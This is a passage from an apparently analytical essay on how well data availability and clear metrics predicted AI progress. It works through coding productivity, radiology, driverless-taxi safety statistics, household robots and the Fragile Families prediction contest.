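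The index leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client, and its briefs contain everything the worker needs, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work.

### Code written and software released

Programming has all three advantages discussed so far: tests, text and money. In contests, AI has outperformed the best people. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

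Results in ordinary software companies are harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. By that crude measure, the extra code was about as good as before.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured what reached users. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If AI sped up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8, and left everything else at its old pace, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had taken up about 36% of the work:

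$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8} = 1.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.36$$

The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of a range, but it shows why a large gain in one step can produce a modest gain overall. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it. Brand and Burnham expect workers in other professions to follow programmers in delegating more of the execution and spending more time planning and checking results.

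### The 2016 entry

| | Programming | Mathematical proof | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | Millions of public projects | Hundreds of thousands of papers, tens of thousands of computer-checked theorems | No shared collection |
| Verifier at the start of 2016 | Test suites, contest judges | Proof checkers | None |
| Labelled-data forecast | Arguable | No | No |
| Checking forecast | Yes | Yes | No |
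| Test level | 2025 | 2025, at the Olympiad | Not reached (41.3%) |
| Expert level | Partial | 2026, on some open problems | Partial |
| Routine use | From about 2022 | Beginning | Partial |

Both positive forecasts from the checking version were right, but nobody had stated that version in 2016, so these entries are weaker evidence than Wei's 2025 forecast. It also would not have helped predict when the advances would come, because the first proof checkers appeared in the late 1960s.

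Routine use means something different in mathematics than in programming. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, which include a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly. But he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

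## Radiology: strong test scores and a surviving profession

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that "it might be ten years", according to the website of the podcast Data Skeptic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

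Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton predicted that machines would read scans better than radiologists, and the longer of his deadlines passed in autumn 2026. His prescription also assumed that hospitals would need few radiologists once machines read scans better.

### Labels from written reports

Public collections of labelled scans were small in 2016. Indiana University had released about 7,500 chest X-rays with their reports, and another collection held about 1,000 chest CT scans on which radiologists had marked lung nodules. Hospitals had millions more scans in private archives, nearly all with a written report.

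Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned radiology reports into labels for X-rays. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) describes 108,948 X-rays from 32,717 patients. A program searched each report for the names of eight diseases and was designed to ignore denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia". Later that year the group released ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and 14 labels. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes about 377,000 images from a Boston hospital. Labels that experts assign by looking at the images are still rare, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Peng, 2025).

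### CheXNet and its critics

In November 2017 a Stanford team trained a network called CheXNet on ChestX-ray14 and announced that it detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist. The test used 420 X-rays, which four radiologists had also read, and scored each reader by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of a reader's flagged X-rays that show the disease, and *R* is the share of diseased X-rays that the reader flags. No laboratory test had established who had pneumonia, so the team scored each reader against the opinions of the others. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387.

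Those scores mean the readers often disagreed. If two radiologists each suspect pneumonia in 20 of 100 X-rays and agree on only 8, the F1 between them is 0.4. A network could therefore score higher than the radiologists by staying close to the group's typical opinion, without being better at finding pneumonia. The radiologists also had no patient history or side view of the chest, as the Stanford team acknowledged.

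The Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through the images and found many labels that didn't match them. He also pointed out that doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests. Another problem was that most patients labelled with a collapsed lung had already received a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later measured the effect on a network trained on the dataset. They used AUC, the chance that a system gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, the patients a hospital needs to find.

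### Accuracy at a new hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against about 1% at the NIH. A network could tell which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could score well by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. This shortcut is useless at a third hospital because every image there comes from the same place.

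Newer systems can lose much less performance at outside hospitals. *RADAR*, a model that Alibaba's research arm and a hospital in Hangzhou described in *Science* in September 2026, learned from the reports of more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations. Its average AUC was 0.913 across 146 findings in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, according to the Chinese news report *Hinton错了！* ("Hinton was wrong!", 新智元, 2026). The averages aren't strictly comparable, since each outside centre covered only 68 to 136 of the findings. For prostate scans, Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* that models match experts across several countries, but that their performance drops sharply where a hospital's scans are poor.

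### The Swedish mammography trial

In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had beaten all six radiologists who read the same 500 mammograms. The best evidence on whether such a system helps patients comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read those scoring 9 or below, and two read the rest. Interim results had shown that this cut the number of readings by 44%.

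| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row is the first divided by the sum of the first two. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced years later, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial shows that one radiologist with software can find more cancers than two without it, but not that fewer women die as a result.

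### Tests on mixed cases

Radiologists read a mammogram mainly to answer one question, whereas Radiology's Last Exam, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India, uses difficult cases of many kinds. On its first 50 cases, qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, or 57% with a higher reasoning setting.

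The 2026 version has 200 cases, and readers can state a confidence level or answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who is confidently right on 120 cases and confidently wrong on 80 would get 400 of the 2,000 points, but would get 1,200 by answering "I don't know" on those 80. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. Models built for medicine did badly because they tried to answer almost everything. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

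RADAR did better against radiologists, though it does not cover the chest, brain or bones. 新智元 reports that it was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, and that the three who beat it were senior. With its help, the radiologists found about 10% more of the abnormalities and took 30.7% less time per scan. The comparison with doctors used stored scans. According to a July 2026 review described in AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*, most evidence for such models still comes from benchmarks and past records.

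Other companies are trying to automate the written report. The Australian firm Harrison.ai says its model scored 85.67% on a simulation of a British radiology exam that only 40–59% of candidates pass at the first attempt. But in the company's own *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), 113 people rated reports on 117 cases and accepted 65.4% of the model's drafts, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

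Radiologists who check such a draft may do better than those who start from scratch. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study by the company Aidoc of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, in which the reviewer did not know which reports had begun as AI drafts. Radiologists using the drafts made significantly fewer major errors (Yesil, 2026, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*). This evidence comes from the company itself, and its product is still investigational, so hospitals can't buy it yet.

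### The profession ten years on

The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. That year American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. The American College of Radiology's research institute expects the workforce to grow from about 37,500 in 2023 to about 47,100 in 2055.

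Britain has a 32% shortfall of radiologists, or nearly 2,300 consultants, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures cited by Mall and colleagues. Demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 and the workforce by 4.7%.

Hinton's advice would have made shortages like these worse. American radiologists train for five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped admitting doctors in 2017, the first missing class would have been that of 2022. With about 1,000 radiologists in each class, the country would have had roughly 5,000 fewer by 2026, about 13% of the 2023 total.

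In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", according to The Decoder.

### Why the job outlasted the test scores

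Image analysis is a task with an input, an output and a way to score the answer, while a job is a collection of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and take responsibility for. Four common explanations for why radiology has survived as a profession concern different parts of this distinction between tasks and jobs.

One reason radiologists have kept their jobs is that each dataset covers a single finding, while a radiologist has to notice thousands. This limit on capability explains much of what happened in the first few years. More than 700 AI products for radiology had been cleared for use in the United States by 2025, but most looked for only one or a few findings. Suppose a hospital runs 20 such detectors on every scan and each wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If the errors are independent, 64% of healthy patients will get at least one false flag, and a doctor has to check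 every flag. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford also says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down.

RADAR weakens this explanation. Its developers had earlier built a separate model for each cancer, which took two to three years each time. By training on existing reports, they were able to cover 146 findings with a single model.

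Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's work. A 2013 study at three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other tasks, such as performing procedures, supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI cut all reading time by 30.7%, as RADAR did in its test, it would save only 11% of the working day and let each radiologist handle about 12% more scans. Demand growing at Britain's 2024 rate would absorb that extra capacity in about a year and a half. AI's capability is also limited in the tasks other than reading, but image benchmarks don't measure those tasks.

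Law, liability and payment affect whether AI is adopted. The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, and American insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation. Regulators allow some exceptions. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In the United States, Aidoc's tool for drafting radiology reports received a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up FDA review but does not permit sales.

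Payment can spread a tool that doesn't help, as it did with an older generation of cancer-marking software. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for the software in the early 2000s, and by 2008 about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms used it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. A lack of payment can probably also hold back a useful tool.

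The last explanation is that doctors order more scans when radiologists can read them faster. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008, Mousa reports. Better scanners and an ageing population contributed, so faster reading doesn't explain the whole increase. Extra demand protects radiologists only while each scan needs some of their time, because a machine that could do the whole job alone would read the extra scans too.

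The balance between these explanations has shifted since 2016. For most of the decade, the systems weren't good enough to work alone except on narrow questions. By 2026 some were good enough to change staffing, at least in breast screening, where the Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021 and took almost five years to report in full. Better benchmark scores would not have made the trial faster. Capability is still a limit on mixed cases, particularly because models don't reliably identify when to hand a case to a doctor. Training also matters because, as Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, a doctor must understand the task to check a machine's answer.

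### The 2016 entry

| | Breast cancer on mammograms | Broad reading of scans | The radiologist's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | A few thousand public cases, more in private archives | Small public collections, millions of private scans with reports | None |
| Metric at the start of 2016 | AUC, cancers found and missed | None in common use | None |
| Forecast under the rule | Arguable | No | No |
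| Test level | 2020 | 2026 for abdominal CT, nearly reached for mixed cases | No test exists |
| Expert level | 2026, sharing the reading with a radiologist | Not reached | Not reached |
| Routine use | Partial, as an aid | Beginning, as an aid | None |

The mammography forecast depends on whether private archives count as available data. A forecaster who counted them would also have predicted that AI would master broad reading, even though that task had no agreed metric, and the prediction would have been early. The RADAR paper appeared on 18 September 2026, a few weeks before the end of the ten years Hinton had allowed.

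## Driving and household robots

In 2016, the year Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, car companies and their founders were making equally confident forecasts about driving. A forecaster who followed the rule would also have been optimistic about driving, since anyone with a windscreen camera can record it and people agree that a good driver arrives without hitting anything. The same forecaster would have been pessimistic about robots that fold laundry, since there was hardly any recorded data on household tasks and no shared measure of success.

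### The datasets and the forecasts

The leading public benchmark was KITTI, which researchers in Karlsruhe and Chicago released in 2012. They recorded about six hours of traffic around Karlsruhe with cameras and a laser scanner, and drew boxes around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images. A program was credited with finding a car if its box overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 70%. Two larger collections, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and the Waymo Open Dataset, followed in 2019, each with about 1,000 clips of 20 seconds.

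Scores on these benchmarks rose quickly. On KITTI's standard test of locating cars in three dimensions, a leading system scored about 64% in 2017 and another about 81% in 2020. But the forecasts were about driving, and the benchmarks measure only whether a program can detect other road users.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not by 2017 |
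| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Almost none in 2021 |
| 2016 | Steven Shladover, Berkeley engineer | Cars that can drive anywhere: about 2075 | Still open |
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Driverless taxis with free choice of destination within part of a big US city: not before 2032 | In San Francisco by 2024 |
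| April 2019 | Musk | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's service began in 2025, with an employee in the car |

The companies had a product to sell, and the dates they predicted were years too early. Brooks, a well-known sceptic, predicted a date at least eight years too late.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it began letting anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

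Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state regulator's ride counts that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year before. This figure excludes cities in other states, such as Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Nearly half the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California that quarter carried no passenger. The driverless cars also stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff about 162,000 times, or roughly once every 200 miles.

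By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024. All the rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

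| Kind of crash | Waymo, no driver | Human drivers | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | IIHS |

The two IIHS rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A fair comparison took a lot of manual work, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars for *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS result. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the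 company's fame. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%. These judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each.

The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% below people's in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, on a small sample. Waymo puts its injury crash rate in San Francisco 90% below the human rate. The two San Francisco figures differ in which crashes they count, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people overall is solid, since Waymo and IIHS reached that result by different methods. The size of the difference is less certain, and the result applies only to Waymo because the other companies don't publish their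 mileage.

### Counting deaths

In 2016 nobody could have made such a comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, a report published that year by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do.

Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rate per mile, *r*, is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet with that rate drives *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no worse, *n* has to be large enough that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

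$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance the formula gives for deaths. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the formula gives 3.9 million miles. Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

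Testing on a perception benchmark takes far less time than road testing. A program that handles ten images a second can process KITTI's whole test set in 13 minutes, so a team can try several ideas in a day and keep the best. Strictly speaking, a team that changes its driving software has to start counting miles again, because a different system drove the earlier ones.

The figure of 275 million is a minimum that assumes no deaths at all. With one death it rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Proving that a fleet is better than people takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles, the distance needed for a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

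$$n = 0.872 \times 10^{-8} \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{1.09 \times 10^{-8} - 0.872 \times 10^{-8}}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles}$$

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 95% and 80%.

At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million in July 2026. Whether it has passed the test depends on which deaths count. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports up to the end of 2024. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police accounts in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the national rate also includes deaths regardless of blame. However, the national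 rate counts each death once and divides the total by the miles of all vehicles, so counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo is a harsher test than human drivers face. If only these two deaths count, the threshold is 578 million miles, which Waymo is unlikely to reach before 2027.

Some researchers reject the premise. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that a few million miles are enough in the United States and China, and that only Sweden, where fatal crashes are very rare, needs as many as 1.9 billion. That is hard to accept, because human drivers average about 92 million miles per death and would usually cover a few million without one. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the better objection that cars are tested before they go on the road, so road miles add to confidence engineers already have.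 It also acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

In practice, serious injuries have replaced deaths as the measure of safety. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too wide for chance to plausibly explain. It is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths.

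### The long tail

Most driving is routine, so crashes are rare and recorded driving contains few examples of what goes wrong. Engineers call the many kinds of rare situations the long tail. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles. After a fleet has driven 10 million miles, any given kind has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of not having appeared yet, so the fleet still meets a new kind every 2,700 miles. After 30 million miles, it meets a new kind about every 20,000 miles. Real events vary in frequency, and the rarest keep appearing for the first time long after that.

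Rare situations led to two crashes that, as Teoh and colleagues note, helped to shut down the companies' programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from any crossing. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and kept restarting its prediction of where she was going. In 2023 a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, misjudged what kind of collision it had been in, and dragged her while pulling over.

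Simulation lets engineers expose driving software to events that the fleet has rarely or never met. Waymo had driven about 20 billion simulated miles by 2020, against 20 million on public roads. In 2021 it reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided a crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and in 82% of those where it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company, and a simulator can only test situations that somebody has thought of or that software can generate. Waymo now also uses a generative model to create such situations, including a tornado and an elephant in the road.

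End-to-end training is meant to get more out of ordinary driving recordings. Older systems used separate code for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into steering, usually by copying human drivers, so every recorded trip is a labelled example. A known flaw of copying is that careful drivers hardly ever drift towards the kerb, so their recordings don't show how to recover. In 2018 Waymo researchers found that 30 million examples of good driving weren't enough to train a reliable planner by imitation alone, and they had to add artificial swerves and simulated collisions.

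Tesla switched its driver-assistance software to an end-to-end network in 2024 and can draw on its customers' cars, which have recorded far more driving than Waymo's fleet. Tesla still began carrying taxi passengers more than four years after Waymo. Waymo's cars also have laser scanners and detailed maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but the larger dataset didn't make Tesla first.

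Rare situations still cause problems for Waymo too. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars blocked junctions because too many of them sent queries to remote staff about dead traffic lights at once. Hubbard notes that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026.

### The data gap for household robots

At the start of 2016, robot learning had nothing like ImageNet. Each laboratory used its own robot, objects and measure of success. In one of the largest experiments, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta at Carnegie Mellon University had a robot attempt 50,000 grasps over 700 hours. People put text and photographs on the web in ordinary life, but they don't record the force in their fingertips when they wash dishes.

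In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that and the available robot data the "100,000-year data gap". Someone reading 240 words a minute without a break would read 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly what the largest models of the time trained on. That November the American company Generalist announced that it had 270,000 hours, or 31 years, of data on robots and people handling objects.

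Goldberg doubts that the usual shortcuts will close the gap. Simulators work well for walking and acrobatics but poorly for handling objects, because contact, friction and cloth are hard to model. Self-play also needs a good simulator. Videos of people don't give the hand's exact motion in three dimensions. Operators can steer robots by remote control, but eight hours of their work yields at most eight hours of data. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so they can then collect data on the job, as Waymo's cars did. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that works this way.

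One objection is that reading time is the wrong unit. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, notes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's eyes take in roughly 2 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over that time, which is comparable to a language model's training text. By that measure, the data already exists in video, and researchers still need a method that learns from it. Goldberg would reply that a child also gets data from touch and movement.

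Another objection concerns how fast the gap of 876 million hours could close. At the 10,000 hours a week Generalist said it was adding, closing it would take almost 1,700 years. A million robots working eight hours a day would close it in less than four months. The shortage could therefore end abruptly, but only after companies have sold a million useful robots.

The most serious objection is that a model can transfer what it learns from one kind of data to a task with little data of its own. Transfer helped a lot with translation into languages with little paired text, and robots may not need any robot data to learn about the world if they can learn about it from the web.

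### Robot foundation models

A robot foundation model is a network trained on many robots and tasks, which engineers then adapt to particular jobs. Most start from a model already trained on pictures and text, and are then trained to output movements. π0.5, from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, is a good test of transfer. In April 2025 the company showed it tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never trained in, though it often made mistakes. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing household jobs, in about 100 homes. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

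Success rates depend heavily on who chose the test.

| System and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Six long tasks, including origami, after extra training on each | 79% average success |
| π0-FAST, Physical Intelligence, tested at the University of Pennsylvania, 2025 | Over 300 attempts at unfamiliar tabletop tasks | About 42% average progress |
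| Winner of the BEHAVIOR challenge, late 2025 | 50 simulated household chores, with partial credit | 26% |
| GEN-1, Generalist, April 2026 | Repetitive jobs, including folding T-shirts | 99% average success |

The two high figures come from companies testing their own robots on tasks the robots had practiced, while the low ones come from outsiders testing with unfamiliar objects or long chores. The 99% is the most recent result, and much of the improvement since 2025 is probably real, but that result is for a repetitive job at a fixed workstation, which is closer to factory work than to housework. Physical Intelligence made similar progress in November 2025 by training its model on the model's own attempts and on operators' corrections, which at least halved the failure rate on several tasks, including laundry.

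A success rate for folding laundry means little without an agreed test. In 2010 a Berkeley robot folded 50 towels out of 50 without any large dataset, but it took about 25 minutes per towel, which was too slow to sell. Speed, the variety of clothes and the room all matter, and each company sets them differently.

Reliability is hard to prove for household robots too. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot succeeds at least 99% of the time needs 299 successes in a row. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time and does 20 chores a day would still fail about once every five days, sometimes while handling glass. When the Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators take over chores the robot hadn't learned. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) write in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that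 humanoid robots have yet to show they can do meaningful handling work, but that this could change quickly.

### Missing data or hard skills

The slow progress of household robots fits the rule, but it also fits a simpler theory that physical skill is hard for machines, perhaps because evolution spent so long refining it. Progress in walking favours the rule. Walking is a physical skill at least as old as handling objects, but engineers can simulate it well and write down the objective, roughly "move at this speed without falling over". Legged robots now train mostly in simulation and have improved very fast. The quickest humanoid in the Beijing half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 and about 50 minutes in 2026, faster than any human runner.

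Factory robots complicate the link between large datasets and mastery. They have welded and painted cars for decades, more precisely than people, with no learning and no dataset, because every car arrives in the same place. Robots can therefore do precise physical work without data when nothing varies. Homes are hard because they vary, and learned systems handle variety by training on many examples of it.

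The two explanations are also hard to separate, much as they were for RNA. Robot data is scarce partly because robots aren't yet good enough to be worth their cost, and the skill looks hard partly because there is so little data. If robots spread through warehouses and factories first, as Goldberg recommends, the next few years should show how much of the difficulty came from a shortage of examples.

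### The 2016 entries

| | Driving | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | KITTI's six hours of traffic, plus companies' private recordings | Tens of thousands of recorded grasps |
| Metric at the start of 2016 | Detection scores for seeing, crashes per mile for driving | None shared |
| Forecast under the rule | Yes for seeing, arguable for driving | No |
| Test level | No agreed test against people | No agreed test |
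| Expert level | By 2024, within Waymo's service areas | Not reached |
| Routine use | Partial, in 14 American cities by September 2026 | Vacuuming and mowing only |
| Lag from dataset to first public service | 8 years (KITTI, 2012) | None yet |

A forecast that AI would master driving has come true late and only in part. IIHS notes that cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions do not yet exist, and the companies that promised a service by 2021 would have been wrong at their own deadline. A stricter forecaster could have predicted that AI would not master driving, because a crash rate that takes 275 million miles to measure isn't a usable metric. That prediction would have been right until about 2020.

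Household chores lack large datasets and clear metrics, and so far AI has not mastered them, apart from vacuuming. The Roomba, which went on sale in 2002, used simple hand-written rules for bouncing off furniture, and its makers needed neither a dataset nor a benchmark.

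## Large datasets and clear metrics that did not deliver

Waymo's cars did arrive, though years later than the car companies had forecast. Other fields have had large datasets, clear metrics and hundreds of competing teams, but the predictions are still poor, and lists of successes leave these cases out.

### Children's lives at fifteen

The Fragile Families study follows American children born in large cities around 2000, mainly to understand families formed by unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, teachers and children, visited their homes and gave the children vocabulary and reading tests. Social scientists have used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

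Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a contest built on the study. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether it had been evicted, the main carer had been laid off, or the carer had joined job training. Entrants saw the answers for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families from the other half. The metric was:

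$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome for family *i*, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted outcome and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

The contest ran for five months in 2017, and 160 teams made valid entries. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome or a similar one at age 9.

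The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades, and combining their predictions helped little.

### Days in hospital

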